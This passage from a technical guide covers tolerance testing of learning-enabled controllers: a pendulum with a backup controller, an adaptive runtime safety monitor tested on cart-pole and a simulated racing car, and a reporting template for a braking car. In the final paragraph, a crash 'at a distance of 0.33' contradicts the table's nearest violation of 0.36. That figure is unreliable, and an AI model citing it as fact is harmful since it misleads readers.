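| Mass | Steps on which the backup acted | Same, after domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 × nominal | 30.5% | 0% |
| nominal | 0% | 0.04% |
| 1.3 × nominal | 5.0% | 6.4% |

A lighter pendulum swings faster for the same torque, so the monitor's model underestimates its motion. At 0.7 times the nominal mass, the pendulum stayed stable in all 100 episodes, but the backup's share of the steps varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points. Episodes that began near upright rarely triggered the backup, while those that began at larger angles triggered it persistently. The heavier pendulum is just as far from the nominal mass but needed the backup only a sixth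 as often, so results from changing the mass in one direction are a poor guide to the effect of changing it in the other.

Haroon and colleagues left the mass out of the policy's observations because the policy would otherwise need a way to identify it during operation. Training with masses from 0.6 to 1.4 times nominal removed the need for the backup at the light end. At the heavy end, the average was slightly higher than before, but it varied so much between episodes that the difference means little. These results come from one training run of each policy.

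The stability at 0.7 times the mass is a test result. The paper's proof covers the backup acting on a linear model with the nominal mass, and even there it doesn't guarantee that the angle stays below the monitor's limit. An analyst therefore has to run the tolerance analysis again on the policy, monitor and backup together.

A backup that never acts is also untested. In the same study, a simulated drone flew with mass changes of 30 per cent without triggering its backup. The proof for the backup doesn't hold at the update interval used, so those flights are evidence only about the policy. The analyst should force the backup to take over in some runs, especially near the edge of the tolerance set.

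### A monitor for unfamiliar conditions

A failure map covers only the deviations the analyst thought of. One response is to raise an alarm whenever the system's data look unlike its training data, but unfamiliar conditions aren't always dangerous. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a cart-pole controller. The researchers changed gravity and the pole's length and mass. Many of the runs looked very unlike the training runs but still had high robustness values.

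Their monitor predicts the robustness value directly. It takes the system's last five states, predicts the next five and calculates their robustness against the STL requirement. It raises an alarm if the predicted robustness is below a safety margin calculated from its recent prediction errors.

The monitor adjusts the margin through a permitted error rate, which starts at 10 per cent. Each time the true score is worse than the margin allowed for, the monitor lowers this rate by 0.45 percentage points, which tends to widen the margin. Each time the margin was sufficient, it raises the rate by 0.05 points. One miss therefore offsets nine successes, which keeps the long-run share of misses close to 10 per cent however conditions change. Because this is only an average, it doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch a particular crash.

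In one test, a simulated small racing car drove round a square corridor using 21 laser distance measurements. Lin and colleagues then removed five of them:

| Monitor, with five measurements missing | Violations it warned of | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction without a margin | 48% | 100% |
| With the adaptive margin | 56% | 92% |
| With the adaptive margin and a retrained predictor | 94% | 76% |

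Most of the improvement came from retraining the predictor on runs with large prediction errors under the same fault. When the fault first appeared, the monitor would have missed nearly half of the violations. After retraining, about one alarm in four was false. The monitor also keeps the original predictor and switches between the two as it runs, because in a similar test with three measurements missing, the retrained predictor was more accurate on the difficult parts of the course but lost accuracy on the rest.

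The monitor needs no access to the controller's internals, so it could work with one that is sealed. But it assumes perfect knowledge of the car's position and the map. A real car that lost part of its laser data might also lose some of this information, so the test probably overstates how well the monitor would work.

### What the report must state

A report should state every choice behind its tolerance figure, including the range widths, which readers of the CarRun results of Zhang and colleagues have to infer. Here is what it should contain, with made-up entries for the original braking car:

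| Item | Entry for the braking car |
|---|---|
| Requirement | □(d > 0) over the whole run, for every arrival speed from 9 to 11 m/s |
| Parameters and nominal values | brake strength 1, delay 0 s; both constant during a run |
| Deviation range and its source | strength 0.5 to 1, delay 0 to 0.5 s; from data sheets and wear limits |
| Scaling | each change divided by its range width (0.5 and 0.5 s), Euclidean distance |
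| Upper search | CMA-ES, 100 deviations |
| Lower search | CMA-ES, 100 runs per deviation |
| Repeats | 3 searches with different seeds; nearest violations at 0.36, 0.38 and 0.41 |
| Smallest violation | 85 per cent strength, 0.1 s delay, arrival at 11 m/s; score −0.34 m, distance 0.36 |
| Lower bound on the radius | none |
| Simulator validation | 20 real stops with good brakes, up to 0.3 m longer than simulated; none with weak brakes |

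Without the entry "none", readers may mistake the smallest violation for a guaranteed limit. If the analyst has a lower bound, the report should give it with its assumptions. The report should also identify the controller and simulator versions, since a software update can invalidate every other entry.

A defensible claim based on this table would be: "In simulation, the car hit the obstacle from 11 m/s with brakes at 85 per cent strength and a delay of 0.1 s. Three searches of 10,000 runs each found no violation closer to the nominal values, but a closer one may exist. We have not checked the simulator against a real car with weak brakes."

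Reporting that "the car is safe for deviations of up to 36 per cent" would overstate what the search established. The claim is also false, since the car crashes at a distance of 0.33. The percentage is misleading too, because 0.36 is a distance in range widths. A mechanic could easily take it to mean that the brakes can safely lose 36 per cent of their strength, but the car would then need 18.9 m to stop from 11 m/s and has only 15 m.
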